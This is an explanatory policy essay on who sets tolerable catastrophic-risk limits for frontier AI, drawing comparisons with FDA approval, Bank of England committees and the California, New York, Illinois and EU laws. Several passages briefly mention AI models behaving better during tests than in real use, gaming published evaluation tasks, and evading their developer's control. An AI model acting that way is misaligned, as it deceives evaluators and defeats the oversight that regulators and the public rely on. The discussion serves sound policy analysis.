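The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed an FDA-like regime for AI to Congress in 2023, and by 2026 there was talk in the White House of FDA-style clearance. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, examines what such a regime would require. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and uses the test data to decide whether to allow that step.

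A regulator needs both a veto and the power to require tests. A company has less reason to run an expensive test that might count against it if the regulator can't block the product, and the regulator has little to base a veto on if it can't require tests. A firm that expects to seek approval for many products also has a reason to be honest with the regulator, because a bad reputation could delay its next approval. The same reasoning plausibly applies to AI developers, which earn much of their revenue from their newest models.

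Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that help approval regulation work in medicine. The table compares them with frontier AI.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product to approve | A molecule that stays the same after approval | A model that the developer or its customers can alter after approval |
| Known firms | Companies that register their trials and patents | A few large developers, but many firms that adapt and deploy models |
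| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, counted in large samples | Tests of capability and behaviour, with no agreed way to turn results into a probability of catastrophe |
| Testing that the regulator can see | Trials that the agency follows as they proceed | Internal tests that a developer may not document or share |
| Development that the regulator can see | Doctors and insurers mostly avoid unapproved drugs | Large training runs use computing power that others can detect, but small modifications may escape notice |
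| Supporting institutions | Prescribing doctors, insurers and courts | Similar institutions at an early stage |

A legislature could improve several of these by defining which changes to a model require a new approval and by giving inspectors access to a developer's test records. It would also have to pay for enforcement, since even drug companies often neglect studies they have promised. Carpenter and Ezell report that of 85 follow-up studies attached to drugs the FDA approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 after five years.

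Measuring the risk is harder. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. A regulator would need about 30,000 independent years of use without a catastrophe to show, with the same confidence, that a model's risk of causing one is below 1 in 10,000 a year. AI testers have to rely on substitutes for the harm, as the FDA did with amyloid, but they have no large trials to show whether those substitutes predict the harm.

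AI test results may also mislead in ways that drug trials don't have to allow for. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. A drug can't respond to being in a trial, but Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training could produce models that behave better during tests than in actual use.

The timing of approval would need to change too. A failed drug usually does little harm in storage, but someone could steal an unreleased model or misuse it inside the company. Approval might therefore have to come before training or internal use, when the regulator has the least evidence. The FDA can also order a dangerous pill off the market after approving it, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights.

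An FDA for AI would also have to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit, which Congress never settled for medicines. That matters less for medicines because the patient usually bears the risk and gets the benefit, and can refuse the drug after talking to a doctor. Someone with pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept a drug that probably won't work. People who might die in an attack that a frontier model made possible have not accepted that risk, and may never have used the model. An agency that balanced benefits against risks case by case would be deciding for them how much risk to accept, unless a legislature had set a limit first.

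Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet but that lighter rules could help create them. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation, though it also lists measures governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models. The FDA's powers grew in stages. Congress began in 1906 by letting the government act against bad drugs already on sale. But the laws of 1938 and 1962 both followed disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning incrementally works badly if the first disaster is hard to recover from.

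## Banks: targets set by governments, decisions taken by central banks

The NRC chose its own safety goals, and Congress never told the FDA how much risk to accept for how much benefit. British monetary policy divides the work more clearly. A minister sets a numerical target for inflation, and a committee of experts decides how to meet it. Parliament later set up a similar committee to prevent banking crises, but ministers have not given it a numerical target. Banking crises resemble AI catastrophes more than inflation does because they are rare and very damaging.

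### A target for inflation

Until 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates. Gordon Brown gave up that power within days of becoming Chancellor in May 1997, and the Bank of England Act 1998 put the new arrangement into law. HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025) explains that the Act requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once every 12 months. Since December 2003 the Treasury has defined it as a 2% annual rise in consumer prices. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee then sets the interest rate that it expects to bring inflation to the target. Five of its nine members are Bank officials, and the Chancellor appoints the other four from outside.

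If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the Governor has to send the Chancellor an open letter explaining why, what the committee is doing about it and when inflation should return to target. The letter carries no penalty. When inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the Governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote the required letters and stayed in office. But the rule makes a named person explain a failure that everyone can see, and a Chancellor can't easily blame the committee for pursuing a target that the government chose.

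The Treasury kept the power to direct the Bank on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", but an order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used this power. A Chancellor who did would have to admit to overruling the committee, whereas Sebelius presented her refusal of Plan B as a judgement about data.

This delegation is fairly easy to justify because it hands over few choices about values. Tucker (2016) notes in *The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes* that monetary economists generally see no long-run trade-off between growth and inflation, so a society gives up little by keeping inflation low. He therefore thinks it tolerable that the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve define price stability for themselves. Another reason to keep politicians away from interest rates is time inconsistency, meaning that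 they may promise low inflation and later have an incentive to break the promise. A witness before a UK Parliament committee added a constitutional argument that unexpected inflation reduces the real value of government debt, so ministers who control it can in effect tax savers without asking Parliament.

### Whether independence lowers inflation

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), which compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. They scored each central bank's independence by averaging two existing indexes, which drew on features such as who appointed the bank's governors. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3% a year. Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent, averaged about 8%. Countries with independent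 central banks did not grow more slowly or have higher unemployment.

A comparison of 16 countries can't easily separate the effect of independence from the effect of whatever led countries to choose it. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and voters who hate inflation may both punish governments that allow it and support a central bank that resists it. Adam Posen made a related objection in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), but he treated banks and other financial firms as the main opponents of inflation. Once he accounted for the strength of their opposition, independence no longer predicted inflation. In *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998), he also found that countries with independent central banks did not lose less output than others when they brought inflation down. This is a problem for the commitment argument, because people who believed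 the bank's promise should have moderated their wage and price demands sooner.

Changes within one country are a better test, since national culture changes slowly. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, used bond prices to infer what inflation investors expected many years ahead. Before the Bank of England became independent in 1997, economic news moved those expectations in Britain, as if investors doubted that policy would hold inflation steady. After independence, the news largely stopped moving them. Thomas Drechsel, in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), used records of contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials. He found that pressure of the kind Richard Nixon applied before the 1972 election raised prices persistently but did not raise output.

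Larger comparisons disagree about whether central bank independence lowers inflation. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2020) found lower inflation in developing countries whose laws gave the central bank more independence. Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2021) used methods designed to separate cause from correlation and found no strong support for the claim that long periods of independence lower inflation. These results are compatible if political pressure causes inflation but laws often fail to prevent that pressure.

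Bank supervision is more like AI regulation than setting interest rates is. *Does Regulatory and Supervisory Independence Affect Financial Stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) found that banks had fewer bad loans after reforms that gave their supervisors more independence. This is encouraging, though the finding is about bad loans, which are common enough to count every year, unlike banking crises.

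### A stability objective without a number

The reforms of the late 1990s also took banking supervision away from the Bank of England. The Bank got it back, with greater powers, after the financial crisis of 2007–09, as Tucker recalls in the Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*. In his view, the standard defence of central bank independence is no longer enough once a central bank is also a regulator.

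Parliament created the Financial Policy Committee in 2012 to look for threats to the financial system as a whole. The Prudential Regulation Authority, another part of the Bank, supervises individual banks. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) sets out the committee's legal duties, which are to help protect and enhance the stability of the financial system and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The law does not authorise the committee to act in ways it thinks would significantly damage the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth in the medium or long term. Parliament has therefore ranked the committee's objectives clearly, as Tucker wants, but it has not said how much stability is enough.

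The Chancellor writes to the Financial Policy Committee every year. The Monetary Policy Committee's remit sets a target that it must pursue, but this letter consists mostly of recommendations. The Financial Policy Committee must comply or explain, telling the Treasury what it will do about each recommendation or why it won't act. It replied to the November 2025 letter within four weeks (Bailey, 2025). The Chancellor has firmer power over the committee's secondary objective, which is to support the government's economic policy. Because the Chancellor specifies what that policy is, the content of the objective can change without a vote in Parliament.

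Parliament keeps more control over the committee's powers. The committee can give regulators binding directions only with tools listed in a Treasury order that both Houses have approved. In 2015 they approved tools that limit mortgages relative to the value of a home or the borrower's income. It makes sense for Parliament to approve these tools, because limiting large mortgages makes a crisis less likely but also prevents some people from buying a home. The committee can make recommendations without such an order. In 2025 it recommended letting individual lenders make more loans that are large relative to the borrower's income, as long as these stayed at around 15% of new mortgages across all lenders. The Chancellor thanked it for helping thousands of people become homeowners.

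Treasury orders also define which financial activities need a licence, and orders that extend the list need Parliament's approval. If the committee wants the list extended, it has to show that regulators can't deal with the risk under their existing powers. The boundary matters because business moves across it. British companies got 43% of their debt from markets and other non-bank lenders before the 2007–09 crisis, and more than 55% by 2015.

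### Who chose how rare a banking crisis should be

A bank's capital is the part of its funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators state the required amount as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. On 2 December 2025 the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the major banks from 14% to 13%. One percentage point equals roughly £18 billion of capital across those banks.

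The committee weighed the effects of capital on economic growth, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), and did not start from a tolerable frequency of crises. More capital makes crises rarer and less severe, but it makes loans slightly more expensive every year, which reduces investment.

The method comes from *Measuring the macroeconomic costs and benefits of higher UK bank capital requirements* (Brooke, Bush and colleagues, 2015), a study by Bank staff. They multiplied the fall in the yearly chance of a crisis by the total cost of a crisis, estimated at 43% of a year's GDP, and subtracted the yearly output lost because loans become more expensive. They estimated that loss at 0.01% to 0.05% of GDP for each extra percentage point of capital. The table applies these figures to their estimated crisis probabilities.

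| Increase in capital | Conditions | Yearly chance of a crisis | Yearly benefit, % of GDP | Yearly cost, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 8% to 11% | Average | Falls from 0.8% to 0.5% | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| From 11% to 14% | Average | Falls from 0.5% to 0.4% | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| From 11% to 14% | Peak of a credit boom | Falls from 2.9% to 2.2% | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

In average conditions, raising banks' capital requirement from 8% to 11% is probably worthwhile, and raising it from 11% to 14% probably isn't. At the peak of a boom, the benefits of the second increase are at least twice its costs, which is why the committee can raise an additional buffer when lending grows too fast. The 13% benchmark is an underlying 11% plus 2 percentage points for risks that the official risk weights miss. On the 2015 estimates, 11% implies a crisis about once in 200 years in average conditions,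 or once in 34 years if conditions always resembled the peak of a boom. These frequencies are by-products of a calculation about growth, and nobody chose them as tolerable.

The calculation still contains value judgements. It measures a crisis by lost output, so prolonged unemployment for a few people counts the same as slightly more expensive loans for everyone if both reduce output by the same amount. It leaves out the costs that a British crisis would impose on other countries. It discounts future losses at the rate the Treasury recommends for public spending, so the staff took at least that figure from an elected government's guidance.

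The estimates also depend heavily on the staff's models and assumptions. For banks with 8% capital, one model put the chance of a crisis at 0.5% a year and the other at 1.8%, although the historical rate in advanced economies was about 4% a year. The staff adjusted the lower model upwards and averaged the two. They also assumed that new procedures for winding up failed banks would make crises shorter and less costly. If those procedures did not work, the best level of capital could be up to five percentage points higher.

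The committee had technical reasons for lowering the benchmark. Some banks had become less important to the system, and better measurement of risk from January 2027 should by itself lower requirements by about half a percentage point. But 13% is towards the lower end of the range the committee considers best for growth. Bank staff also found 14 studies published since 2015 that estimated an optimal level, and all supported the committee's level or a higher one.

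Six days before the announcement, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, wrote that the review should strike "the optimal balance to deliver resilience, growth and competitiveness". This was a form of pressure, though the review was already under way and she did not suggest a figure. An elected official named the considerations, and appointed officials decided how much weight to give each.

Tucker thinks this is not enough. He separates a standard of resilience, meaning how severe a shock the system should withstand, into a tolerance for crises, a model of how losses spread and an estimate of how often shocks occur. Experts can study the last two, but the tolerance has to reflect what the public wants, so elected politicians "must choose or bless the standard of resilience". There is little to trade off with inflation, but nobody knows how much prosperity a country would lose by eliminating financial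 crises.

He adds that the tolerance need not be a single figure. People might insist that payments never stop but accept a few months in which new loans are hard to get. The standard he implies with the word "bless" is also low. He thinks the EU roughly meets it, because ministers and the European Parliament write international capital standards into law. He finds a weaker democratic imprint in the United States, where agencies adopted standards that the President had endorsed with other leaders at a G20 summit.

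Tucker acknowledges that politicians have good reasons to avoid the choice, since they like to take credit and shed blame. A Chancellor who declared one crisis a century acceptable would be blamed when the crisis came. Politicians may also interfere after setting the standard. According to Money and Banking, Tucker worries that the agencies that maintain financial resilience have too little protection from political influence.

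Even so, a Chancellor could put a figure in the annual letter, such as a yearly chance of 1 in 100 by the committee's estimates. The committee would keep much of its power, because it would still produce the estimates. But if the required capital then fell, the public could see whether ministers had accepted more risk or the experts had revised their model.

### Stress tests

A stress test turns a standard of resilience into a test a bank can pass or fail. The Bank of England has the major banks calculate their losses in the same hypothetical recession. Suppose a bank has £14 billion of capital and must still have £7 billion at the worst point. It passes if it would lose £5 billion, but if it would lose £8 billion, it has to raise capital or take less risk.

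The 2025 stress test scenario included a 28% fall in house prices and 8.5% unemployment, and the Bank of England concluded in its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) that the banks could keep supporting the economy through it. Because every bank faces the same scenario, outsiders can compare the results, and no bank can choose a scenario that favours it. The Bank has since moved its main test from every year to every two years.

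The usefulness of a stress test depends heavily on who designs the hypothetical crisis. Ireland's two largest banks passed the European supervisors' test in July 2010, but that November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, made its test too predictable. It published its entire model and then left the main parameters unchanged for years, as Frame, Gerardi and Willen describe in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). The companies passed until shortly before the government took them over in 2008.

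Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It had grown too recently to have taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. The test might not have caught the problem anyway, because the main scenarios of that period assumed interest rates would fall.

### Emergencies that need several consents

On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. California's regulator closed the bank the next day and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge. The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000, but more than 90% of the money in the bank was above that limit. US law normally requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, which would have left companies waiting for part of the money they needed for wages.

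In 1991 Congress wrote an exception for failures that threaten the wider financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board have to recommend using it. The Treasury Secretary then decides, in consultation with the President, and the GAO reviews the decision. On 12 March 2023 both boards voted unanimously to recommend the exception. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen consulted President Biden and approved full protection for depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which had failed that day. Shareholders got no protection, and the FDIC later charged other banks to cover the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits.

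Requiring several consents makes action less likely, though it did not make this decision slow, as the whole process took a weekend. Suppose each of three decision-makers recognises a real emergency 90% of the time and mistakes an ordinary failure for an emergency 20% of the time. If they judged independently, all three would approve 73% of the necessary rescues and 0.8% of the unnecessary ones. In practice they see the same data and share the same fears, so the protection against unnecessary rescues is weaker.

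This bias towards inaction is sensible for bank rescues. Every rescue gives large depositors less reason to care whether their bank is sound, and the general rule is meant to stop officials from making tempting exceptions. Requiring several consents also prevents one frightened official from abandoning the rule. But the consents are not equally independent, because a President can replace a Treasury Secretary or FDIC directors who refuse, while the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case leaves the Federal Reserve's governors harder to remove.

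Another reason to involve politicians is that a rescue can put taxpayers' money at risk. Legislatures control taxation, and money spent on a bank can't be spent on a hospital. The British government put £45.5 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 and 2009 and had recovered about £35 billion by the time it sold its last shares in 2025. Financial experts could estimate that loss, but they had no authority to decide that the public should risk it. HM Treasury therefore tells the Financial Policy Committee to minimise the risk that public money will be needed, and reserves the decision on whether to use it for the Chancellor and itself.

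Requiring such consent can also be dangerous. In September 2008 the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue fund while the financial system was close to collapse, then accepted a revised version four days later. Governments have since tried to reduce the need for such votes by making a failed bank's investors bear the losses. In March 2023, on the weekend that the American authorities rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, the Bank of England sold the bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1, in consultation with the Treasury and without using taxpayers' money.

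### A remit for frontier AI

An AI regulator could adopt the published remit with few changes. Each year, a minister would rank the regulator's objectives and state how much catastrophic risk the government accepts, and the regulator would have to reply in public. The Financial Policy Committee's letters contain no such figure, so a legislature that wanted one would probably have to require it by statute, as the 1998 Act requires a definition of price stability. The legislature should also write any secondary objective into the law. Otherwise, a minister could use that objective to press for faster releases without openly raising the permitted risk.

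Using the same tests for all firms would also help, because developers currently measure risk from different baselines. A regulator could give every frontier model the same tasks, allow testers the same time and apply the same pass mark. Given the experience with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it should keep some tasks secret and replace them often, since a developer could train a model to pass published tasks without making it safer. It would also need several quite different scenarios, or it might repeat the Federal Reserve's mistake of testing for the wrong movement in interest rates.

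Joint consent needs more adaptation for AI. The American exception relaxes a protective rule, and its closest equivalent would be permission to release a model that exceeds the risk limit. Requiring several bodies to agree to that seems right. But when a model may need to be halted in an emergency, waiting a few days for agreement could do more harm than acting without it. One official should be able to issue a short order alone, but extending it should require others' consent. Similarly, under the Treasury's power over interest rates, ministers can act at once but need Parliament's approval after 28 days.

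The central bank model fits AI worst on the choice of a target. A Chancellor can choose 2% inflation without deciding how much prosperity to give up for it, but a minister who limits AI risk has to make that decision. Monetary policymakers can also notice and correct their mistakes, because wages and prices rise too fast when interest rates are set too low. Tucker points out that officials responsible for financial stability don't yet know which figures would reveal a comparable mistake.

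An AI regulator would know even less, because AI has no record comparable to the 23 banking crises since 1980 in the main historical dataset that Brooke and colleagues used. Even with that dataset, their two models gave very different results.

Bank regulators can also rely on capital, which protects against most dangers because it absorbs losses whatever their cause. A regulator who makes banks hold more capital because it wrongly expects a property crash may still have made them safe enough to survive a cyberattack. Many AI safeguards are narrower. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't stop a model from helping someone attack a power grid. Protecting a model against theft and being able to withdraw it quickly are more general precautions, so a regulator that can't yet estimate the risks well has good reason to require them first.

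## Frontier AI laws that let the developer choose the limit

The American and European laws on frontier AI contain no figure comparable to the inflation target that Britain's Chancellor publishes every year, or to the goal that the NRC eventually published for deaths near a reactor. California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophe in numbers but let each developer decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. The European Union also lets developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, although the European Commission can overrule them afterwards.

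### What three states mean by catastrophic risk

The first of these laws was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

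New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, use the same definition. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The numbers in the definition set how severe an event must be. A risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues use the term, also needs a likelihood, which the states have not set. Suppose one developer estimates that its model adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such an event, and another estimates 1 in a million for its own. A court might find the second risk too small to be "material", but none of the three laws forbids the first developer from releasing its model.

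### What the published framework must contain

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. It must also describe the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. With each new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

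The legislature did not tell developers where to set those thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for legislators, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

Once a developer has published a threshold, though, the state can enforce it. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation of its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million. These penalties give developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen, while another promises only to consider such a result carefully. If both release a model that triples the chance, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

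The $1 million fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, so damage to the company's reputation is probably the greater deterrent. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is mostly right, though SB 53 makes concealment riskier by protecting whistleblowers and forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

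### The limit that New York removed

New York's legislature originally passed a bill that limited the risk itself. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Attorney General could have sought a court order requiring the developer to comply, and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

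"Unreasonable" is no more precise than "adequate protection" in American nuclear law. But Congress gave nuclear regulators the job of interpreting that phrase, and New York's bill gave no agency an equivalent job. The developer would have decided first how much risk was unreasonable, and a court could have overruled it later, perhaps after the harm had happened.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the law with California's.

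The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so New York cannot act against a developer simply because its model is too dangerous. The act does forbid a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a statement of its name, addresses, owners and contacts, and pays a share of the state's costs. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

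Hochul had a fair point about the wording. The legislature could have addressed it by stating a limit or telling an agency to set one, but removed the prohibition instead. In California, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or very large damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*), but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 was narrower from the start, and its supporters then dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to reduce opposition. In both states, elected officials considered stronger rules and chose to leave the limit with developers.

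### Who may change the definitions

The Californian sponsors also gave up the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final version instead has the state's Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider whether the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer are out of date, but it has no duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

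New York gives its experts somewhat more power. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise oversees banks and insurers, can write rules to implement the law and may consider requiring more reports. It could probably ask developers for much more detail about their thresholds, but a court would be less likely to let it set the maximum tolerable risk, because the law it implements is about transparency. In Illinois, the emergency management agency recommends updates in a yearly report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

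| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who defines a catastrophe | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| Who sets the tolerable likelihood | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who advises on changing the law | Department of Technology | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
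| Required outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What an auditor in Illinois will check

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence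 Safety Measures Act*, the report must include whether the developer has followed its own framework.

Suppose a company's framework permits release unless a model makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed in producing a pathogen. Tests show an eightfold increase, and the company releases the model. The company passes its audit if it ran the tests it described, reported the result honestly and sent it to the right executives. The auditor has no mandate to decide whether the public should have to accept an eightfold increase. In a bank stress test, by contrast, the central bank chooses both the scenario and the pass mark.

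Checking compliance is still worthwhile because a company under pressure to release a model may shorten its tests or reinterpret its thresholds, and few outsiders would notice. Auditors who see several frameworks may also learn which promises are too vague to check. But Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. The developer can also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, and it redacts the report before publication.

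A legislature that wants someone to judge a developer's risk limit would have to provide a standard other than the developer's own. Proposals to license private verifiers, such as California's SB 813, are one way to do this.

### The European Commission's reserve power

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but a developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate other models that it considers equally capable. The Act describes systemic risk as a large effect on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and doesn't set a number even for how severe the harm must be.

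The Commission can change the computing threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This seems a sensible way to set a technical threshold, because the Commission can act quickly and elected politicians keep a veto. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or should be classified as having systemic risk. The panel cannot restrict a model, but its alert gives the Commission grounds to investigate.

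Developers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act does not state how much risk may remain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, leaves that question largely to the developers who sign it. Each signatory sets out in a safety framework how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It normally defines measurable tiers of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and it adds a safety margin because its estimates may be wrong. The signatory then commits to continue development and release only if the risk is acceptable by these criteria.

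A signatory must justify its criteria and give its framework to the Commission's AI Office. This is stricter than the American laws, under which a developer describes its approach without having to justify it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through experts it appoints. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require stronger safeguards. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, hundreds of times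 the maximum for a first violation in any of the three states.

The Commission does not have to accept criteria that it considers too lax, because the duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from the Act and signing the code does not remove it. If a signatory's framework permitted the release of a model that triples the success rate of inexperienced attackers, the Commission could test the model, conclude that this is a serious concern, and require the developer to improve its filter or withdraw the model. The Commission would then be judging for itself how much risk is tolerable, one model at a time, without having published a limit beforehand.

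The burden of proof would also be heavier for the Commission than for a drug regulator. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective before selling it, but the Commission needs evidence of danger to demand stronger safeguards for a model that may already be on sale. The Commission can instead open talks with the developer and make binding any commitments the developer offers. Such talks may produce better safeguards quickly, but they resemble case-by-case bargaining, and the public might never learn how much risk the two sides agreed to accept.

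### A pledge withdrawn and a threshold crossed

Company frameworks are older than the laws that now require them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, with a pledge to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

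A reasonable argument for this change is that if one developer stops while the others continue, the public still faces the others' models, and a careful company loses influence over how the technology develops. But the change is also a case of time inconsistency, since a company that made the pledge only to itself can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive.

SB 53 was already in force, but it gives no official the power to prevent such a change. The law requires a developer that materially changes its compliance framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 was also separate from its voluntary policy, so California might not have been able to enforce a pledge in that policy. A legal limit would have weakened the argument about competitors, because every developer selling in the same market would have had to follow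 it.

OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra was a test of how a company applies a threshold it has kept. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A model could count as Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI required adequate safeguards before releasing a High model. For a Critical model, it also required them during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

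In September 2026 OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, then began releasing it two days later. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported, and made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests.

The 2025 framework allowed the release of a model rated "Critical" if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group made a recommendation on that point, the company's leaders decided, and a board committee oversaw them. A restricted release could therefore comply. It is harder to tell from outside whether OpenAI met the requirement for safeguards during development. According to Reuters, the company said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. But a model acquires its abilities before anyone classifies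 them, and only the company could know how early the warning signs appeared.

OpenAI put no number on "sufficiently" in the 2025 framework. An auditor checking compliance with such a rule would have to accept the company's interpretation or set their own limit. OpenAI had also left the safeguards for a Critical model to be specified later, so it may have had to choose them while an expensive model was awaiting release.

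OpenAI also set a higher threshold for severe harm than the states did. Its 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $10 billion in property damage would fall far below that threshold, though it would be ten times California's threshold of $1 billion. SB 53 now requires large developers to address these smaller disasters too, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its framework.

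### Regulating the company instead of the model

The laws also have to specify which developers they cover. Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, argue that a law should apply to large AI developers as companies. It could cover a developer based on its yearly spending on AI research or computing, instead of the computing power used to train a particular model.

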